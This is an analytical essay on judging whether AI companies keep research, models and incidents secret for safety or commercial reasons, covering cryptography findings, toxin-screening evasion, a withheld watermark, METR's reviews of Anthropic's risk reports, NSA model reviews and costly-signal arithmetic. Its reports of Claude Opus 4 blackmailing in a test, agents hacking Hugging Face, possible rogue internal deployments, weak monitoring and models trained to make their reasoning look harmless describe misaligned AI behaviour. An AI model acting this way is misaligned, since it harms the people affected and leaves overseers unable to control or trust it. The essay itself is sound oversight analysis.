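Critics had accused the labs of drumming up publicity even before the joint statement. The Information's *Why Anthropic’s Cryptography Findings Spooked Encryption Experts* describes vague social media posts by employees and claims from researchers that they had seen the findings. In the two weeks before the lattice papers appeared, rumours grew, including false claims that someone had broken RSA, one of the best-known encryption systems. Walsh (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI encryption scare was a PR stunt. It didn’t break anything*, complains that security staff had to drop other work to answer questions about the rumours.

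The timing fits this reading, because Anthropic first sold shares to the public on 19 November, according to a photo caption in ABC News' report. That was three days after it sent the lattice results to reviewers. Rumours that its models were cracking codes could have impressed investors, but could also have alarmed them.

But Walsh is complaining about results that Anthropic published in full, and advertising is a weaker explanation for withholding the other discovery. VandeHei writes that the private talks with officials began in the summer and stayed secret for months, so Anthropic kept quiet about them throughout its share sale. Constantin notes that the companies confirmed their role only after the government's warning and a Financial Times report two days before the joint statement.

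An advertiser might also withhold details to hide how weak a result is. Whitehouse's statement that the discovery was valid makes that unlikely here. He said his agency had learned of it from its American partner through classified channels, so he was not just repeating a company's press release.

The evidence therefore favours a safety motive for withholding the methods, although the government's role makes that evidence weaker than it looks. It is less clear whether the secrecy was wise. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, reports that people speculated in the absence of details, with some fearing that banks were days or weeks from being vulnerable. Secrecy also protects nobody if the methods are stolen, and Constantin (2026), in *Labs told NSA they could plausibly break encryption with more compute*, cites a Financial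 Times report that both companies remain vulnerable to state hackers.

### Toxin designs in the hands of a third party

Government pressure was less of a complication in an earlier case from biology. Companies that make DNA to order use software to screen for dangerous sequences. In 2023 Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, began to worry that people could use freely available AI tools to redesign toxins so that the software missed them (Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project*). He and his colleagues tested this and found that some AI designs could evade the screening. *Science* published their paper in October 2025.

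The researchers wanted to warn people about the gap without giving anyone the designs. *Science* rejected their first submission because the description was too vague for others to reproduce the work. Horvitz was not surprised and told The Tech (2025) that replication by bad actors was "the exact same thing we’re trying to avoid".

The eventual solution was tiered access, which gives different people different amounts of the data and methods. Microsoft set this up with the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit (Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*). WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows* reports that IBBIS, not Microsoft, decides who has a legitimate reason to see the restricted material. The Tech reports that *Science* had never used such a system before.

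Commercial motives explain this secrecy poorly. Microsoft has no obvious way to sell toxins that evade screening, and a company guarding a trade secret probably wouldn't let an outside body decide who may see it. The first rejection also suggests the researchers were willing to risk losing a prestigious publication, although they may have hoped the journal would accept the vague version.

Embarrassment doesn't explain the secrecy well either. The makers of the screening software had the most to be embarrassed about, and the published paper exposed the software's weakness. In July 2026 much the same team published another paper on the weaknesses of screening, *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026). Staff of Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies, which sell DNA, co-wrote it. So the researchers discussed the weakness in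 public but restricted the material for exploiting it, as one would expect if they feared misuse.

IBBIS, the nonprofit that runs the access system, is not fully independent. The Tech reports that Horvitz endowed it, and it is among the institutions listed on the 2026 paper. But the arrangement lets qualified outsiders check the work, which they cannot yet do with the undisclosed cryptographic weaknesses. CIRG has asked AI labs to tell cryptographers what they tried, which systems resisted and how much effort each took. If Anthropic and OpenAI let a vetted panel see this information, it would be harder to suspect them of hiding anything for commercial reasons.

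### Safety research that stays unpublished

Companies also withhold work that seems likely to protect people. Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI engineer, wrote in *Reflections on OpenAI* (2025) that much of the company's safety work went unpublished and that it should do more to publish it. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish, with a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Former staff told the newspaper that the company had become especially wary of papers that might help competitors or make Gemini look worse than rival models.

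Safety explains some of this secrecy, because attackers can learn from a paper on how to get around a model's safeguards. But competition better explains a fixed six-month embargo, because a head start over rivals loses value with time, while most dangerous knowledge stays dangerous. An embargo for safety reasons would more naturally last until somebody had fixed the problem.

Safety research can also be worth a lot of money. Researchers developed reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, partly to make AI systems do what people want. The method then helped turn text generators into chatbots that companies could sell. Business customers will pay for a model that doesn't leak their data or ignore instructions, so a company may hide a way to prevent these failures for the same reason it hides any other improvement. Such research should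 be counted as commercially valuable, whatever the intent behind it.

Fear of embarrassment is another motive for secrecy, because a company that publishes bad news about its own model may suffer for it. In May 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4 had resorted to blackmail in a test scenario, and many headlines treated this as a fault specific to Claude. A competitor that had seen the same behaviour in its own model would have learned from the coverage that it was safer to keep quiet.

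Most unpublished work probably stays unpublished because writing a paper can take weeks, many results are small or negative, and researchers would rather start the next experiment. A missing paper is therefore very weak evidence of a bad motive. The evidence is stronger if the researchers had finished the paper and a manager stopped it, because lack of time no longer explains why it wasn't published.

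### The watermark that OpenAI did not release

OpenAI's text watermark is a clearer case, because the tool was reportedly finished. ChatGPT writes by repeatedly choosing among likely next words or parts of words. A watermark shifts these choices slightly, in a pattern that readers don't notice but a detector can find. The Wall Street Journal reported in August 2024 that OpenAI's system had been ready for about a year and was 99.9% effective given enough text. Teachers wanted such a tool to catch students who handed in essays written by ChatGPT.

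According to the newspaper, OpenAI had surveyed ChatGPT users and found that nearly a third would use it less if it added watermarks and a rival didn't. This makes competition a strong explanation, even though nobody was going to buy the watermark. The commercial risk was that OpenAI would lose customers by using the watermark, not that rivals would copy it.

OpenAI gave other reasons. It said that people could defeat the watermark by translating the text or having another model reword it, and that the tool might stigmatise people who use AI to help them write in a second language. The watermark would still catch many people who don't try to evade it. The concern about stigma is a safety motive in the broad sense, because it is about harm to others, but it has little to do with misuse by criminals.

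Two other releases are useful comparisons. OpenAI released a detector for GPT-2's text in 2019, when it had no chatbot customers to lose, although that detector was less accurate. Google DeepMind released the code for its own text watermark, SynthID, in October 2024, after trying it on about 20 million Gemini responses. Google had similar reasons to worry about unfair accusations, but it also had fewer chatbot users to lose than OpenAI. Both comparisons suggest that fear of losing users was a major factor in OpenAI's decision, but they don't show that its concern for second-language writers was insincere.

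### Incidents that come out late

When a company's model breaks into someone else's computers, the company can hardly sell information about the break-in, but disclosing it could be embarrassing. The company may also have good reason to wait, because other attackers could use the same route if it describes the break-in before the victim has fixed the vulnerability. Investigators also need time, as Anthropic's did when they searched its test runs for the hacks it disclosed in July 2026.

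These reasons justify secrecy only for a time. Once the victim has fixed the vulnerability, publishing an outline of the incident usually adds little danger, and a company can announce that something happened before it knows exactly why. OpenAI's response to a hack in July 2026 gives a rough idea of how long an investigation takes. Its models had inadvertently broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. On 26 August, at most eight weeks later, OpenAI published a report admitting that it could have reacted sooner to prevent the hack (The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026)).

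A company that stays silent for three months about a similar incident therefore has more to explain. The delay wouldn't prove embarrassment, since some cases are more complicated and the police or the victim may have asked for silence. Safety explains the delay well if the company told the victim at once and published soon after the victim fixed the hole, but embarrassment is more likely if it waited until a journalist or regulator forced it to come forward. Competition rarely explains much of the delay, though customers may leave a company whose models they no longer trust.

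### How to apply the test

The test takes four steps, and it is best to finish the first three before looking at what the company did with similar items.

1. **Name the item exactly.** "Cryptography research" is too broad, because it covers the existence of a weakness, the algorithm affected, the attack itself, the way the model found it and the date. A company may withhold each of these for a different reason.
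2. **Estimate who could profit from the secrecy.** Rivals are the obvious people to consider, but there may be others. Bitcoin's security depends on a kind of mathematics that the joint statement neither cleared nor named as affected. The Rupture Brief reports that Bitcoin's price rose by about $1,400 and fell back on the day of the statement, so a trader might have paid to know more. The company may also profit by keeping customers who would dislike the item, as with the watermark.
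3. **Estimate who could be harmed by publication.** This requires a particular attacker who has the skill and equipment to use the item and doesn't already know it. Outside experts are better judges of this than the company, provided they have seen the details. It also helps to ask who is harmed by the secrecy, since a protective tool does no good in a drawer.
4. **Look for a matched item that the company published.** The best match has about the same commercial value and a very different hazard, like Anthropic's lattice attack. If the company published the harmless item and withheld the dangerous one, that supports a safety motive. If it withheld both, the judge should suspect competition, embarrassment or lack of time. A match from another company is weaker, because the two may have different customers and different lawyers.

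When there is no match, or only the company knows how dangerous the item is, the judge should stay close to the odds they started with.

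## What is shared in confidence with governments and evaluators

A company can let outsiders judge how dangerous a secret is without publishing it, by showing it in confidence to a safety institute or an outside evaluator (an independent organisation that the company lets examine its models or safety claims). Whether the company does this is evidence about why it keeps the secret from everyone else.

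### Why a refusal reveals more than sharing

Suppose a company won't publish some test results because criminals could learn from them. That doesn't justify withholding the results from a vetted reviewer with secure computers, so if the company refuses the reviewer too, it must have another reason for that refusal.

When a company refuses to share information with a reviewer in confidence, trade secrets explain the refusal only a little better than safety does, because a reviewer who has signed a confidentiality agreement is unlikely to pass them to a rival. The company more likely fears that the reviewer will find a fault, delay a launch or publish an unfavorable assessment. The refusal is therefore evidence against a safety motive, but the company may be trying to avoid embarrassment as much as to protect its profits.

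Sharing information in confidence is weak evidence of a sincere safety motive, because it takes little effort and gets the company free expert testing, which a company that cared only about profit would also want. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that the American safety institute, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day.

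The probabilities below are invented, and show how much the test depends on the reviewer's security.

| Observation | Probability if safety-driven | Probability if commercial | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares with a secure reviewer | 0.95 | 0.70 | 1.4 |
| Refuses a secure reviewer | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.17 |
| Shares with an insecure reviewer | 0.60 | 0.55 | 1.1 |
| Refuses an insecure reviewer | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.9 |

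A judge who starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that the company's safety motive is sincere would raise that estimate only to about 58% after learning that the company had shared with the secure reviewer, but would lower it to 14% after learning that it had refused. If the reviewer's security is poor, neither sharing nor refusing would change the estimate much.

The numbers also apply only if sharing was voluntary. If the law required it, nearly every company would comply whatever its motive, so compliance would not be evidence of sincerity or commercial interest.

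### Good reasons to refuse

Attackers do target evaluators. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests frontier AI models, disclosed two incidents in its *Update on Security at METR*. In March 2026 attackers stole a key that let them run public models at METR's expense. In May other attackers probed its systems and tried but failed to reach internal data through an access point METR had left exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers saw nothing sensitive, but it called the incidents near-misses and increased its spending on security. A company could have had a sincere safety reason to hesitate before sending dangerous material to METR that spring.

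The recipient can also misuse what it is told. A company that had found a way to read encrypted messages, and feared what anyone might do with it, could reasonably prefer to tell an agency that does only defensive work rather than the NSA, which breaks codes.

Legal limits also affect what a company can share. It may have promised its customers not to show their data to anyone, and its lawyers' advice can lose legal protection if outsiders see it. Export controls can restrict what an American company may give a foreign government, so Britain's institute might receive less than CAISI for reasons unrelated to the company's motives.

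Whether a company offers an alternative can help show if one of these reasons is sincere. A company that fears leaks can let the reviewer read the material at the company's offices, on the company's computers, and one that distrusts a particular agency can propose another. If it refuses every such arrangement, it can no longer plausibly cite the reviewer's security as its reason for withholding the material.

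### What to ask about an arrangement

When a company says "We worked with outside experts", it could mean that the experts spent a week with the public version of a chatbot or several months inside the company. Five questions help establish which it was.

- Who receives the material? A government agency can sometimes stop a release, whereas a nonprofit can only criticise it. A consultant that the company pays may want to be hired again.
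- Does the reviewer see it before or after release? A reviewer who sees a model early can still change the decision. If the company never plans to release the model, the date that matters is when its own staff begin using it.
- How deep does the access go?
- Who may publish the findings, and can the company veto or edit them?
- Who checks the redactions, meaning the passages that the company removes from the public version? A reader can't tell whether a blacked-out paragraph hides a recipe or an embarrassment, but somebody who has read it can.

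*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) distinguishes between kinds of access an auditor can have. With black-box access, an auditor can only send the model questions and read its answers. White-box access lets the auditor inspect the model's weights and internal activity, or train it further to see what it can be made to do. "Outside-the-box" access covers material about the model, such as documents, code and the company's own test results. This last kind matters most for judging motives, because the auditor can see what the company knew when it decided to keep something secret.

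### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic publishes risk reports, in which it argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe, and has repeatedly shown METR more than it shows the public. The first report covered sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, harmful actions the models might take on their own that could contribute to a later catastrophe. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) lists what Anthropic shared without redactions: the full report, a draft critique by one of Anthropic's own teams, samples of test data, and the internal evidence behind a decision that Opus 4 had not crossed one of the company's danger thresholds. METR agreed that the risk was low.

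METR also sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm. One concerned the model's written reasoning, which is less trustworthy if training has rewarded the model for making it look harmless. Anthropic first answered that this kind of training pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, which it would have had little reason to do if it wanted only an endorsement. It found that the pressure might not have been negligible and revised parts of its report.

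METR wanted to interview Anthropic employees who had not seen the company's answers, but managed only one interview before publication. It also could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power had gone into the newer model.

Anthropic asked METR to comment publicly on the redactions in the report. METR assessed their scope, the reasons given for them, whether they balanced the company's interests against the public's, and whether any of them affected its own disagreements with the report. The redactions were small and marked in the text, and they covered how Anthropic filters data, how it trains models, how its models differ and how its internal research is going. METR accepted Anthropic's two stated reasons, misuse and commercial sensitivity, but explained its view mainly by saying that competitors would plausibly have benefited from the details. At least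 some of this secrecy was therefore commercial, but Anthropic did not use safety as a pretext for it, since it gave the commercial reason itself.

In March 2026, METR reviewed the sabotage report on a later model, Claude Opus 4.6 (METR, 2026). It saw five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public version and received answers to more than two dozen questions. It agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible", though it thought several supporting claims were weak. It was more confident because the public had already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. Reviewers of a model that stays in-house don't have this evidence, so they need deeper access to be as confident.

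A report can also leave out evidence without redacting anything. The report METR reviewed in May 2026, on the danger of AI automating AI research, had no specific redactions to assess. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), the report nevertheless relied substantially on non-public evidence and did not adequately support its conclusion.

The October 2026 review produced the most awkward finding for Anthropic. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the internal version of the company's August report. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, was low, as Anthropic claimed, but mainly because the models were not capable enough, rather than because of safeguards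 or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The public version therefore made the company look better than the private one did. Anthropic may have left out the examples to avoid embarrassment, or for safety, because detailed examples of what monitoring misses could help somebody evade it. It had given the examples to the reviewers and had the right to veto their review or cut any part of it, but Jurkovic and colleagues report that it made no redactions. A company that had hidden the examples mainly to protect its reputation would have been tempted to cut the review's sentence about what they implied. It might also have left the sentence in for fear that the cut would become known,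 so the lack of redactions is only moderate evidence of a safety motive.

### Evidence that could speed up rivals

In November 2026 METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic let METR state its main conclusions freely but removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company described these redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

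That reason fits either motive, because a company would not want to help others go faster whether it thinks AI is advancing dangerously fast or wants to stay ahead of them. The two motives would diverge if another developer credibly agreed to slow down. Anthropic would then have much less safety reason to keep the information from that developer, but just as much commercial reason.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) identifies a difference between Anthropic's public and private reporting that is harder to defend on either safety or commercial grounds. In its public August report, Anthropic described a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the version it showed METR privately, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators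 and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

The public statement matched the central estimate, which the private report also described as more likely too high than too low. But a company's doubts about a number are of no use to criminals and very little use to rivals. The omission may have been only a simplification. If it was deliberate, the most likely motive is that "less than two" sounded more reassuring. METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

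### Four companies in one report

Between 16 February and 16 March 2026, METR also examined how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used AI agents internally. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, and explained how staff used and monitored them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concludes that the agents could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made them very hard to stop.

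According to the redaction statement, no company withheld information important to METR's conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. This reassurance is limited because METR itself decided what counted as important, which it called a subjective judgement. It also acknowledged that companies had removed a number of interesting supporting details that the report does not note. Any company could also withdraw without this being disclosed, as long as it had not yet approved the use of its information. Readers therefore can't know whether a fifth company took part and withdrew, so they can't treat a company's absence from the list as a refusal.

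METR acknowledged that it was so accommodating because it depends on good relations with the companies. It set a fairly high bar for challenging redactions, tried not to invite comparisons between companies, and sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. So if METR doesn't criticise a company, that is weak evidence that there was nothing to criticise.

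The companies' power over METR's text has varied a good deal:

| Publication | What the company could do | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage review, October 2025 | Review the text for confidential information before publication | Made no changes |
| Four-company report, 2026 | Decide which of its non-public information appeared, but not approve the report | Removed some supporting details |
| Misalignment review, October 2026 | Veto or redact anything | Made no redactions, but its feedback led to minor changes |
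| Research-speed assessment, November 2026 | Redact any non-public information, though METR could disclose that it had | Removed most of the most informative evidence |

The right to redact should be judged separately from its use. As the table shows, Anthropic had the most power over the misalignment review but used almost none of it.

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced better terms for METR. It explained in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it could not publish everything because some information would help malicious actors and some was commercially sensitive, "like compute or training information", so it would give METR access like an employee's. According to a Ukrainian news report by Dmytro Sizov (2026), six METR researchers get company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams, and Anthropic encourages staff to talk to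 them as they would to colleagues. The company gave up its veto and can demand redactions only in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legal advice and model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified.

These answer most of the five questions well and also address the worry about leaks, since the material can stay on Anthropic's machines. The November assessment appeared three weeks later under a broader right to redact any non-public information, though it may have started under an older agreement. The next few assessments should show whether the narrow categories still apply when the evidence is commercially valuable.

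Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, doubts that METR could be a real check even on those terms, arguing that it has too few staff and no authority Anthropic couldn't revoke, and that its people would fail the independence rules that accountants follow. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges finds the idea of METR as a check so implausible that proposing it looks like an attempt to avoid oversight. That goes too far, because a company trying to avoid oversight would be unlikely to start by letting evaluators talk freely to its staff. But if Anthropic can end the arrangement at will, it gave up less by agreeing to it than it seemed to.

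Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that while the methods for assessing AI risk are in dispute, other researchers need to see the evidence and not just a trusted party's judgement of it. This would be true even if METR were fully independent. An auditor can check a company's accounts because accountants agree on how to keep them, but nobody has settled how to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control. The argument is about whether secrecy is wise, since a company can share everything with METR in good faith and still leave the public unable to tell whether METR is right.

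### Safety institutes and early access

Leading AI companies agreed at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023 to let governments test their models before release. Politico reported the following April that only Google DeepMind had given Britain's AI Safety Institute anything close to pre-release access, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not.

Anthropic then let the institute test Claude 3.5 Sonnet before releasing it in June 2024. In August, Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements that gave CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, access to their major new models before and after release. The British and American institutes jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before launch and published their findings.

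TIME reported in August 2025 that Google, which had been ahead in sharing models, gave the British institute its next important model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, only after releasing it in March. Sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its commitments, and Google replied that it was keeping them. Either haste or fear of the results could explain the delay. It still counts against the idea that safety came first, because the testers could no longer affect the launch.

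In May 2026 CAISI announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI. It said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Meta was not in the announcement, but it had accepted outside scrutiny a few months earlier by opening its strongest internal model to METR. CAISI didn't need permission to test models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that releases its model weights. In 2025 it downloaded the models after their public release and tested them on its own computers.

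The latest commitments may make sharing more common, but they also make it weaker evidence of a company's motives. In September 2026 Anthropic and other companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the Trump administration's term for AI, and pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Reuters reported in December that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year. The accord is voluntary, but no company wants to be the only one to break a promise to the president. Having an auditor will soon reveal little about a company, so it will be more useful to compare what each auditor is allowed to see and publish.

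### The NSA's review of unreleased models

The NSA has also been examining models that the public has never seen. In August 2026 its deputy director said the agency wanted access to all AI models. *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the agency was taking a key role in the government's new voluntary testing programme, but that the deputy director did not say which companies were participating.

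VandeHei reported in December that the review went further than the public knew. He said the NSA scrutinised unreleased models and occasionally slowed their release, and that the administration had "rejected or pulled back several models". He did not name the models or their makers. He compared the arrangement to a secret regulatory regime and said it was unclear why officials kept it quiet. He also said the NSA was the only federal agency with the skills and staff to test the strongest models properly, which would explain why companies took this work to an intelligence service.

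If the report is right, outsiders have probably misread some decisions. A company that delays a model because the NSA objected looks cautious or short of chips, and may not be free to correct either impression. The government's suspension of Anthropic's Fable in June, by contrast, was public. Anyone judging a company's motives should now give some weight to the possibility that it had no choice about an unexplained delay in 2026, and should not treat the delay as strong evidence of those motives.

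What companies tell the agency, such as their progress on breaking encryption, also doesn't show whether their motive is safety or profit. A safety-driven company would report that progress, but so would a commercial one that wanted officials to clear its next model.

Companies could reduce this uncertainty by saying whether a government agency had asked for a delay. This would not help attackers, though officials might forbid the disclosure.

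### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Formal agreements with evaluators also depend on whether staff feel able to talk to them. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

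The three researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and said that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that communications about the dismissals had discouraged people inside the company from openly disagreeing about safety.

Each side has an interest in its own version. OpenAI had taken part in the four-company report earlier in the year, so it was not refusing to cooperate with METR altogether. If METR already had OpenAI's permission to see what the researchers told it, a wish to control what METR heard would explain the dismissals better than fear of misuse. But if METR did not have permission, or the researchers used an insecure channel, a company with either motive might have fired them.

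It would also help to know how OpenAI has treated employees who were equally careless with a supplier or an investor. If it only warned them, the researchers' account becomes more believable. Neither side has made enough public to settle these points, and METR could help by saying what it was entitled to receive.

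## What restraint costs the company

Showing a secret to an evaluator usually costs a company little, so a company that cared only about money might do it too. Turning down revenue is stronger evidence of sincerity. If a company refuses to sell a model that customers want and gets nothing in return, greed can't explain the refusal. But companies nearly always get something in return, so anyone judging their motives has to estimate what the restraint cost after subtracting those gains.

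### When a signal separates the sincere from the insincere

Rosenstock (2023) argues in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* that a company's statements about its ethics can't show its intentions on their own. To do that, they would have to reliably accompany ethical behaviour, but any company can make them without behaving ethically.

The economist Michael Spence worked out in 1973 when a signal does carry information. His example was education. A degree can show employers that somebody is able, even if the course taught nothing useful, provided that less able people would find it too hard to be worth the effort. For a company that wants people to believe in its safety motive, the condition is:

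cost to a sincere company < value of being believed < cost to an insincere company

A sincere company has a reason to send the signal, and an insincere one has a reason not to copy it, when being believed is worth more than the signal costs the sincere company but less than it costs the insincere one. If being believed is worth more than either cost, both companies send the signal and outsiders can't use it to tell them apart.

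A sincere company and a commercially motivated one lose the same revenue by cancelling a model, but the sincere company sees its overall loss as smaller because it believes it has prevented some harm.

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University, applied this idea to AI in its 2023 report *Decoding Intentions*. CSET distinguishes four kinds of costly signal by when the sender pays:

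| Mechanism | When the company pays | AI example | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Only if it breaks its word | A public promise to test its models | Nobody notices the breach or punishes it |
| Sunk costs | At the start, whatever it does later | Building a large facility for testing models | The money is gone, so it no longer restrains anyone |
| Installment costs | In the future, for as long as it keeps going | Letting others keep account of how its data centres use their chips | The company stops |
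| Reducible costs | At the start, but it may earn the money back | Investing in models that people can interpret more easily | The investment pays so well that a greedy company would make it too |

The report's case study of language models contrasts OpenAI with Anthropic. OpenAI spent about six months on safety work before releasing GPT-4 in March 2023, and published a long account of the model's risks. The report argues that few people noticed this signal because OpenAI had launched ChatGPT a few months earlier, prompting its rivals to rush. Anthropic held back its chatbot, Claude, until others had released similar products. The report treats the revenue Anthropic gave up as an installment cost that made its commitment to safety more credible.

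Helen Toner, one of the report's three authors, sat on OpenAI's board, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, criticized her for the comparison. The comparison also has a separate weakness. Anthropic's delay turned out to be expensive, but hardly anyone in the summer of 2022 knew how much money a chatbot would make. Only the cost Anthropic expected at the time is evidence of its motive, and that cost may have been small.

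Signals can also go out of date. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) studies how the United States could convince other countries that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. Two of the problems it describes also apply to companies. In a "power shift", the sender's future gains grow so large that a cost that once looked serious becomes trivial. In a "type shift", the sender's aims change, perhaps because different people take charge. A company that gave up money for safety in 2023 may not do so again when a hundred times as much is at stake.

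### Estimating the net cost

Suppose a company withholds a model that customers would pay $400 million a month for. If it doesn't have enough chips to serve everyone, withholding the model costs it less than that, though it will probably want people to think it is giving up the full amount. The numbers below are invented.

| Item | Millions of dollars a month |
|---|---|
| Revenue the company's chips could support | 100 |
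| Less: payments from selected customers who still get the model | −40 |
| Less: value of a better reputation | −30 |
| **Net cost, before internal use** | **30** |

The $400 million never enters the sum, because the company could not have earned it. Quoting it would exaggerate the sacrifice more than thirteenfold.

Chip shortages limit sales. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan in September 2026 because use of its Astra models was straining its capacity. A company that is already turning customers away loses less by withholding another model.

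With the same numbers, withholding the model can distinguish a sincere company from one interested only in money. Leaving reputation aside, withholding costs $60 million a month. A company interested only in money would release the model, because the reputation it would gain by withholding is worth only $30 million. A sincere company might value the harm it prevents at $40 million, which reduces its net cost to $20 million. That is less than the reputation is worth, so it would withhold the model.

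Suppose the company can use the freed chips and the model for its own research, and that this is worth $50 million a month. The cost of withholding the model then falls from $60 million to $10 million for the purely commercial company. That is less than the $30 million it gains in reputation, so it would withhold the model too. Outsiders would see the same announcement as before, but they could no longer learn anything about the motive from it.

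If the company releases the model three months later, it may recover much of the lost revenue, unless customers have signed long contracts with a rival in the meantime. The cost of withholding also rises when new chips arrive. If the company could then support sales of $250 million instead of $100 million, the net cost before internal use would rise from $30 million to $180 million. Continuing to withhold the model would then be much better evidence of sincerity than withholding it was at the start.

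Reputation is the hardest item to estimate in money. It includes goodwill from regulators and investors, and the ability to hire researchers who would refuse to work for a careless company. A judge can only try a low estimate and a high one, and check whether the conclusion holds for both.

### Why keeping a strong model can pay

A model that speeds up AI research could be very valuable to use internally. In August and September 2025, Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and elsewhere for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Seventeen expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve systems with advanced coding or research abilities for their own use.

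The interviewers also asked whether companies would release models able to do AI research. Of the 20 people who gave a clear answer, ten expected companies to keep such models internal, four expected companies to release them, and six thought it would depend on factors such as the company.

The participants' reasons were mostly commercial. Preserving a competitive advantage came up in 12 interviews, and limited computing power came up in 10. One participant estimated that $100,000 of computing might do research worth $1 million in salaries, so selling that computing to customers would be a waste. Another expected companies to keep their best model private and use it to train cheaper ones for sale, which would also make it harder for rivals to copy the original by distillation.

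Security, or avoiding the spread of capabilities, came up in only six interviews. Even this category mixes motives, because Field and colleagues include both distrust of what others would do with the technology and worry that rivals would copy it.

Ten interviews included the opposite argument, that companies need revenue and investment too badly to hold a model back. A startup founder pointed out that the labs have to raise another $20 billion every year and that investors want growing sales. This pressure makes a full and lasting withdrawal from the market expensive, but it does much less to discourage a company from selling a slightly weaker model while using the strongest one itself.

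These were predictions by a small group. The researchers invited 182 people, some of them recommended by earlier participants, and got 25 interviews. The interviews can't show why any company has withheld a particular model, but many people who know the industry expected companies to keep strong models to themselves even if nobody was worried about safety. So a judge should not assume that an unreleased model is a sacrifice.

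### OpenAI's pauses and the cancelled Astra

OpenAI slowed its work twice in the second half of 2026. After its agents hacked Hugging Face in July, it paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its latest models for two weeks. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it wrote that its largest planned training run was still on hold. It had also found early signs that an upcoming model, Astra, might be dangerously good at hacking.

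Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) called the delay perhaps the first public case of a frontier lab slowing a model specifically because of cyber concerns. But OpenAI said from the start that it would eventually release Astra. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), it restarted the large run on 28 August and four days later judged the model's safeguards good enough for release. It put Astra in its highest risk category for hacking and limited access to the most advanced hacking abilities. It also warned that the new safety checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, so customers bore part of the burden.

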